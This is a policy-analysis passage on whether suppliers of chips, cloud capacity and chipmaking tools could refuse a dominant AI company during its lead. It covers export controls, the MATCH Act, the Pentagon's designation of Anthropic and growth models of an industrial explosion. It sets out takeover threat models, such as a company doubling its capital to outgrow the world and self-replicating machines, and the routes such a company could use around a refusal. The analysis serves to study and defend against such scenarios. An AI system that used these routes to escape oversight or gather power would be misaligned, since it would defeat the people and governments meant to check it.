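| September 2023 | The Netherlands begins requiring licences for the best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines |
| January 2024 | The last Dutch licences for some of those machines end |
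| April 2026 | Members of Congress introduce the MATCH Act, which would cover more machines and stop repairs |

The Dutch rules came almost eleven months after the American ones, and the last of those licences ended about fifteen months after the American rules. The process was too slow to counter a six-month lead, even though the three governments were close allies and already distrusted the target country.

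Chinese chipmakers used the delay and the gaps in the rules to stock up on equipment, mostly legally. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024, according to the Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The article also cites an estimate that Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts China's purchases of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026 at more than $13 billion.

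Chinese firms can still make advanced chips with DUV machines by exposing each wafer several times. Industry insiders told the Hindustan Times that only about 40 percent of the chips made this way work, compared with the usual 80 percent, so a factory needs about twice as many wafers for the same output. SMIC uses this method to make processors for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, but an analyst at the broker Bernstein thinks Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits any further with these tools. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has grown from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. The controls therefore seem to have set China back several years in advanced chips while giving its own toolmakers more customers.

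Finished chips have been smuggled far more than the largest chipmaking machines. No complete EUV machine is known to have reached a Chinese chipmaker, although the team that built the Shenzhen prototype used parts from older ASML machines. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, US prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Its workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company.

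An extra 140,000 chips is modest for China as a whole but would be a lot for a single company. xAI opened its Colossus data centre in 2024 with 100,000. A refusal aimed at one company would therefore have to let far fewer chips through than the controls on China have.

The United States has also sold exceptions to its own rules. IO+ reports that the government let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. A government that wants revenue or a trade deal can be tempted to abandon a joint refusal, as a supplier can.

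### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would close some of the remaining gaps. It would cover more DUV machines and require licences for repairs and software updates at designated Chinese factories, and officials would refuse those licences as a matter of policy (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). American officials would first negotiate with allied governments. If the allies had not adopted comparable rules within 150 days of the bill becoming law, or up to 240 with an extension, the United States could impose its own rules on foreign machines that contain American technology.

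The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said on a visit to Beijing in November that his government was focused on making sure the MATCH Act would not pass. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that members of the Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress, arguing that the restrictions could undermine the technological lead Washington wants to protect. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, and IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. China has adopted decrees that threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions, so ASML might be unable to obey both China and the United States. As of early December, Congress had not decided whether to add the act to its annual defence bill.

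The ban on repairs would test how much power ASML has over machines it has already sold. One lithography specialist, who writes under a pseudonym, expects the unserviced machines to pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese firm that could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart. The ban could then backfire by training a competitor.

Export controls would be awkward to use against an American AI company. The Netherlands could stop shipments to TSMC, but this would hurt all of TSMC's customers. Taiwan could require a licence for any chips TSMC exports to one named buyer, as it did for Huawei and SMIC in June 2025. But Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence and would be very unlikely to do this against Washington's wishes. The company's own government would be best placed to organise a refusal.

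### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government has already told other firms not to deal with one leading AI company. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, but would not let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk on 3 March, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and its contractors could no longer use them in defence work.

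Hegseth based the designation on two laws, and the courts reached different conclusions about them. In August a federal judge in California threw out the designation under the first law, which covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The judge found that the law did not describe a company enforcing the terms of its contract, and that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. The second law covers manipulation of a product by "any person". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but considered them irrelevant. In October Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that under this interpretation the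 law could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

The designation did not visibly slow Anthropic's growth. Its annualised revenue rose about sevenfold between the end of 2025 and mid-August 2026, and the lost contract was worth about 0.3 percent of the August figure. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted in September that Anthropic had just had two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Associated Press later described that sale, on 19 November, as the largest ever. Anthropic had told a court in March that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and it might have grown faster without them.

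The designation is weak evidence about a supply refusal, though, because it restricted Anthropic's customers and did not require any chip designer, foundry or cloud company to stop selling to it. Hegseth had first announced that no company doing business with the US military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. That would have included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all have defence contracts and provide Anthropic with computing power. The formal order dropped this demand, and the three companies continued to offer Claude to customers outside defence.

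If Hegseth had enforced the first version, Anthropic might have lost much of its computing power within days. Both laws are about what the government buys, so they probably didn't allow this, but cloud companies that depend on government contracts might have complied before a court could rule. A cutoff by cloud companies is probably the quickest refusal a government could organise, because it needs only a few firms, all under one jurisdiction, and affects chips that are already running.

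### Computing power as a lever

Some researchers want governments to have this kind of control over AI developers. The best-known early case for it is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that computing power is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, which can be copied with little effort. Large data centres are hard to hide, officials can count the chips in them, and governments can withhold chips from a developer. The chips also come from a very concentrated supply chain. Governments could therefore use computing power to see who is building powerful AI, to direct resources towards some uses and away from others, and to enforce rules.

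In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues propose enforcement through cloud companies, which would identify their largest customers, record how much computing power they use, and cut off those that break the rules. This would work better than export controls against one dominant AI company, because a cloud company knows its customer and can stop service immediately. It would not work on a company that owned its data centres.

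*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) proposes a way to give governments some control over chips they have already allowed a company to buy. Each accelerator would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that monitored how the owner used it and could enforce limits. But manufacturers would have to build this in before selling the chips, and chips without it will be in use for years.

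Amodei's September proposals relied partly on the same idea. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that his coordinated limits could apply to the computing power used to train a model and to the use of AI to improve AI. The second limit matters because, in a software intelligence explosion, a government would have to restrict how a company used the chips it already had.

The main objections are about who would control the mechanism. Sastry and colleagues themselves warned that it could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and they recommended leaving small-scale and non-AI computing alone. In the Anthropic dispute, the government penalised the company for refusing to help with mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the appeals court upheld the penalty without requiring any bad intent on the company's part. A government able to switch off any developer's chips could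 have demanded much more. If it were allied with the dominant company, it could use the same power against that company's rivals.

Controls on computing power could also entrench the leader, even without a conspiracy. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that a company gains from accepting a burden voluntarily if the state then imposes it on competitors, and suggests that Amodei's plan may work this way. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* likewise predicts that the rules will favour companies that can afford to comply. A limit on new chips could have a similar effect, because the leader already has the most chips and its rivals need new ones to catch up. To hold back only the leader, a government would have to set the limit by each company's share of the world's computing power, or exempt smaller developers. It would need to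 know how many chips every large developer was using, including chips rented through other firms.

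## How an AI company could get around a refusal, and how long that takes

AI companies have ordinary commercial reasons to secure supplies years ahead, and several did so in 2025 and 2026. A dominant AI company could use the same methods to protect itself from a refusal. Most of these methods take longer than six months, so the company would need to start well before any supplier refused to supply it.

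### Long contracts

Anthropic described its supply contracts in the October 2026 prospectus for its public share sale. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) quotes Fortune's estimate that Anthropic had committed between $542 billion and $567 billion to future computing power and infrastructure. An amended prospectus of 10 November put its total commitments at about $900.9 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable unless a serious breach goes uncorrected, and Anthropic has to pay even for capacity it doesn't use.

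In return for Anthropic's guaranteed payments, the cloud companies have presumably promised to deliver computing power. Amazon could still stop serving Anthropic, but it would lose years of those payments and probably owe damages. Anthropic takes a considerable risk to get this protection. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, so the commitments could reduce its margins if demand slowed. A company that expected to dominate the market would worry less about this risk.

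Much of what these contracts secure won't arrive for years. In April 2026, Google and Broadcom agreed to supply Anthropic with about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's TPU chips from 2027 to 2031, according to the investment firm InterCapital. The first deliveries will therefore come at least eight months after the agreement. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Anthropic, Amended* that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments were conditional on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or came with a right to terminate.

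### Renting from a rival

Anthropic got computing power more quickly from a company that had good reasons to refuse it. On 12 February 2026 Elon Musk called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil", but on 6 May Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, from Musk's SpaceX, which also develops the competing Grok models. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) gives two motives: SpaceX wanted revenue from unused chips before its own share sale, and Musk wanted to hurt Sam Altman of OpenAI. If a group of rivals tried to refuse the leading company, either kind of motive could lead a member to break the refusal.

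Anthropic's computing deal with SpaceX was originally worth nearly $45 billion over three years (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). By October it had grown to as much as $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity.

But either side can leave this contract far more easily than Anthropic's others. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that SpaceX itself had wanted a short commitment. Neither side can cancel the first agreement before January 2027 or the second before March 2027, but after those dates either can leave with 90 days' notice. If SpaceX had decided in early December 2026 to refuse Anthropic, it would still have had to supply the company until April under the first agreement and until about the end of May under the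 second. The refusal would have taken four to six months to take full effect, which is most of a six-month lead.

SpaceX might not lose much if it stopped supplying computing power to Anthropic. Anthropic is probably the unnamed customer that provided 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, about $5 billion. But SpaceX told American regulators that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because computing power is scarce. *Anthropic, Amended* warns that Anthropic could lose the SpaceX capacity before its longer-term replacements arrive.

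According to Fortune (2026), Musk wrote that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, though it is unclear whether the contract contains such a clause. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* notes that the short lease also lets SpaceX take the chips back if Grok needs them.

### Stockpiles, chips and factories of its own

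Stockpiling suits cheap materials better than finished AI chips. A stored chip does no work, so a company would do better to buy extra chips early and run them. Storing machines can make sense because a factory may need them all at once. Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027* (2026) describes what may be the most expensive recent example. TeraFab, the chip project that Tesla and SpaceX are building in Texas, expects its first EUV machine several months before its research building is ready for it. The two companies would rather leave the machine idle than lose their place in ASML's queue.

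A company can design its own chip much sooner than it can build a factory. In October 2025 OpenAI and Broadcom announced accelerators designed by OpenAI, with the first racks planned for the second half of 2026 and the last by the end of 2029. Tesla was slower. It finished designing its AI5 chip in April 2026, nearly two years late, and expected to need more than another year to reach volume production, in mid-2027, according to terafablog, an unofficial tracker of Musk's project. Designing its own chips did not make either company less dependent on foundries.

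TeraFab is meant to provide that independence. According to Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026), construction of the $16.8 billion first phase began in Grimes County in October 2026, and later phases could bring the cost to $119 billion. Musk insists that his own companies will build and run it, though he has not ruled out renting part of it to TSMC.

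Estimates of when Terafab will produce chips differ by about two years. Musk wants volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028, with "big error bars", according to The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*. The research firm SemiAnalysis allows 20 months to put up the building, 17 to equip it and 6 to increase output, a total of 43 months that would end around mid-2030. Musk often misses his deadlines, and even TSMC needs time after a building is finished. According to Manufacturing Dive, TSMC has completed its second factory in Phoenix, Arizona, but doesn't plan high-volume production there until the second half of 2027.

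Owning a factory also changes which firms can refuse. TeraFab will use Intel's manufacturing process, and Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026) lists ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron among TeraFab's suppliers. TSMC could no longer stop production by itself, but several toolmakers could, and they would know who the buyer was. So far they seem to be cooperating, since Musk has thanked ASML and the others for delivering early.

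One factory would not make a company self-sufficient. Musk eventually aims to produce a terawatt of computing power a year. Tom's Hardware calculated that this would take about 126 factories for processors alone, costing $3.78 trillion. TSMC has 35 to 50 comparable units, which it built over several decades.

### Buying a supplier

An AI company could also buy a firm that might refuse it. If the owner is willing, the two sides can agree on terms within weeks, but governments then have to approve the purchase. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, agreed in March 2025 to buy the American chip designer Ampere for $6.5 billion and completed the purchase eight months later. Synopsys, which makes chip design software, completed its $35 billion purchase of the engineering software firm Ansys in July 2025, 18 months after agreeing to it, and China was the last government to approve it. SoftBank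 agreed in October 2025 to buy the robot business of ABB, one of the largest makers of industrial robots, and expected to complete the purchase in mid-to-late 2026.

The European Commission has 25 working days for an initial review of a merger and normally 90 more for a full investigation. Together that is 23 weeks, nearly all of a six-month lead, and the companies usually spend months talking to officials before the initial review begins. Governments can also block a foreign buyer on security grounds.

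ASML would be an especially hard target for the hostile takeover that Kokotajlo suggested. Dutch law lets the government stop the sale of firms with sensitive technology. ASML has also given an independent foundation the option to buy as many preference shares as there are ordinary shares. Using that option would give the foundation about half the votes, so a bidder could own nearly all the ordinary shares and still not control the company.

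An AI company in a hurry might try to license a supplier's technology and hire its staff instead of buying the supplier. In December 2025 Nvidia reportedly paid $20 billion to license the technology of Groq, a start-up that designs AI chips, and hired its founder and other senior staff. Because Groq remained a separate company, the deal did not have to wait for approval as a conventional takeover would. An AI company could do the same with a start-up that makes robots or light sources. It would gain less from such a deal with Zeiss, whose value lies largely in its factories.

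### When suppliers and customers own each other

A supplier that owns part of an AI company shares in its success, which makes refusing less attractive. Without a stake, a supplier should refuse when Δp × L > π, that is, when the loss it expects to avoid exceeds the profit it gives up. If it holds a fraction h of the company's shares, the condition becomes:

Δp × (L − h × V) > π

V is how much dominance would raise the company's value. If V is $1 trillion and L is $50 billion, a 5 percent stake cancels the supplier's loss. The supplier then has no financial reason to refuse, even if refusing would be decisive, and with a larger stake it would gain from the company's dominance.

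Amazon, Google and Microsoft all own shares in Anthropic, supply it, buy from it and compete with it. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI and xAI, which both use its chips. Shishene Jing, who worked on the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into such partnerships, warns that Nvidia could favour the companies it part-owns when chips are scarce, though she notes that no public evidence suggests it has. She also thinks SpaceX may compete less hard with Anthropic now that it profits from Anthropic's growth.

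ASML's stake in Mistral has the opposite effect, because it gives ASML a reason to hold back Mistral's competitors. But the €1.3 billion ASML paid is less than four weeks of its profit at the third-quarter 2026 rate, so the stake probably has little influence on its decisions.

AI companies can own part of their suppliers too. In October 2025 AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it installs up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips and as AMD's share price rises. The last stage requires a price of $600. The deal raises π, because AMD's share price now depends partly on OpenAI's orders, but leaves L the same, because AMD gets none of OpenAI's profits. Once OpenAI holds the shares, it can also vote against directors who would refuse to supply it.

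Even suppliers with no such deals may have the same owners as their customer. Large funds that hold TSMC and ASML can now also buy Anthropic's shares on the stock market, and they might gain more from Anthropic's dominance than they lost on the suppliers.

All this assumes that shares in a dominant company would still be worth something to outsiders. Kokotajlo argued that suppliers would end up with money and nothing important to buy. A company powerful enough to ignore governments could probably ignore its shareholders too. A supplier's board that took this seriously would give its stake little weight and might still refuse.

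### Davidson's race against time

To know how long a refusal needs to last, we have to know how long the company needs. In Davidson's example, as Forethought published it, the company acquires $1 trillion of machines and factories and then has nine months before a rival's AI catches up. If its capital doubles every month, it ends with:

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

A company that starts with $1 trillion and doubles its capital every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. It would pass the rest of the world's roughly $400 trillion after about 8.6 doublings (log₂ 400), with only 11 days to spare. If a refusal stopped its growth for two of those months, it would complete only seven doublings and reach $128 trillion. That is about a quarter of the combined total, so the company would still be alarmingly powerful. If its capital took a year to double, it would have only about $1.7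 trillion after nine months (2^0.75), and no refusal would be necessary.

The margin is thin because Davidson chose the doubling time that would be just fast enough. For other cases, the delay that a refusal has to cause is:

Delay = length of lead − 8.6 × doubling time

| Doubling time | 6-month lead | 9-month lead | 1-year lead | 2-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | About a day | 3 months | 6 months | 18 months |
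| One month | None | 11 days | 3.4 months | 15.4 months |
| Two months | None | None | None | 6.7 months |
| One year | None | None | None | None |

The table assumes that the company has its $1 trillion of capital on the first day of its lead and that the rest of the world doesn't grow. It also treats a delay as a complete halt. Refusing one input would normally only slow the company down, so the refusal would have to last longer than the table shows.

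Davidson first bet against the company because he estimated that machines would take about a year to double soon after the arrival of AGI. He later moved the start of the clock to the end of the software intelligence explosion. He reasoned that if rivals still own more machines when their AI becomes as good as the company's, they will build more in their next doubling than the company has ever built, learn more from doing so, and pull ahead. But their AI only catches up after the company's rapid progress has ended, so the company's capital has to overtake theirs between the end of the explosion and the時 their AI catches up.

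In the version he came to find most plausible, the company has a six-month lead and only $250 billion of capital, which doubles in about a month at first and then faster. If it kept doubling once a month, it would reach $16 trillion in that time. To pass $400 trillion, it would need 10.6 doublings, or one every 17 days on average. Accelerating growth helps a great deal, though. If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, the company in the original nine-month example could start with a doubling time of 2.4 months and still reach $512 trillion.

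### How fast machines could make more machines

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most detailed recent estimate of how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Binder used US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, together with the machines and buildings each one holds. He added the robots and computers needed to replace all human workers, then calculated how fast the whole system could expand if it reinvested everything it made. It doubled about once a year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction delays. If people consumed half the output, it doubled every 20 months.

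Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in six weeks. But a growing economy also needs power plants, buildings and machine tools, which would slow growth because they take much longer to pay for themselves. He expects that if AGI arrived today, electricity generation would take about four years to double and total output would take several.

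His estimate assumes 2017 production methods and no new technology, so very capable AI should allow faster growth. A single company could also grow faster at first than a whole economy by concentrating on robots and buying its electricity, buildings and steel from others. But it can grow this fast only while others keep selling to it. If they refused, it would have to produce the slow inputs itself, and its doubling time would move back towards a year. A refusal that lengthened the doubling time would harm the company far more than one that only delayed it by two months.

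Real industries have grown much more slowly than Davidson's scenario requires, even with willing suppliers. ASML plans to grow by 30 percent a year, which means doubling in 2.6 years. American military aircraft production doubled about every 16 months during the Second World War, and TSMC's advanced packaging capacity doubled about every 11 months in 2024 and 2025. Shipments of humanoid robots are on course to double about every six months between 2025 and 2026, but they are growing from a tiny base and use parts from existing factories. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which is exceptionally fast but would still use up nearly all of a six-month lead.

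Some economists expect no acceleration. In 2024 the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add only about 1 percent to American GDP over ten years. He reasoned that companies could profitably use AI for about 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks and would save 14.4 percent of the cost of each, which would raise productivity by about 0.7 percent (0.046 × 0.144). Additional investment would bring the GDP gain to about 1 percent. Binder objects that Acemoglu effectively assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities for a decade, and AI has already moved well beyond them. The estimate therefore gives little guidance about a company whose AI could do all intellectual work.

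A better objection is that a few tasks may be hard to automate and hold up everything else. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. That reply works for a whole economy, but the company in Davidson's example has to recruit its workers from outside. By the time it had as much capital as everyone else, it would need roughly a twentieth of the world's workforce, or about 180 million people. It would have nine months to hire them, and they would outnumber the American workforce.

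*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder about his calculations. A reader who reposted it thought the calculations proved that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little evidence of how likely it was. That seems right, since the calculations assume that machines can do every job.

Kokotajlo thinks the company might not need ordinary factories. He gave a chance of more than 5 percent but less than 50 that superintelligent AI could design microscopic self-replicating machines and build them in under three months, using perhaps thousands of laboratories around the world. Davidson agreed that the chance was more than 5 percent. Most of the suppliers discussed so far could not prevent this. The laboratories could refuse to run the experiments, but there are many of them, and each might see only a harmless-looking part of the project.

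### How long a refusal has to last

A refusal only has to last until a rival has comparable AI, because the dominant company then loses its advantage and suppliers have somebody else to sell to. In 2025 and 2026, rivals usually caught up with the leading company quickly. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released the similar R1 four months later. Forethought's essay suggests that merely announcing o1, with a graph of how it improved, made it much easier to copy. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad within days of each other. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new flagship coding models on 5 February 2026.

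Davidson took the recent lead between American companies to be about three months. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. These figures compare public models, so a company that kept its best system private could be further ahead than outsiders knew. The same lead would also matter more if AI were doing the research. Davidson thought that in a very fast software intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast.

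The table compares these leads with what suppliers could do. The replacement times again assume that the company has made no preparations.

| What suppliers refuse | When the company runs short | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Rented computing power, on SpaceX's terms | After 90 days' notice | 8 months or more for new capacity |
| Advanced packaging | After 2 months | 6 to 12 months |
| Leading-edge fabrication | After 4 months | 6 to 18 months |
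| HBM, if it has no supply agreement | When stocks run out | Several years for a new maker |
| New EUV machines | After more than 6 months | At least 2 to 3 years |
| Rare-earth magnets from China | When stocks run out | Years |
| Humanoids from one maker | Hardly at all | Weeks |
| Copper from one producer | Never | No need to |

If the company had a three-month lead and TSMC refused to make its processors, its supply of chips would not fall until about a month after the rival had caught up. If TSMC refused to package them, the company would be short of chips only for the last month of its lead. But three months would be far too short for the company to outgrow everyone else, even if its machines doubled every month. With a two-year lead, it probably could outgrow them at that rate, but it would also have time to move its chips to another foundry, buy a robot maker and perhaps open a factory.

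Refusal therefore has the best chance of changing the outcome when the company's lead lasts between about nine and eighteen months. Suppliers would have to refuse near the start of the lead, because chips already in production would keep arriving for months. At that point the suppliers would have seen only short leads, and they would have to give up a very good customer without knowing whether this lead would last longer.
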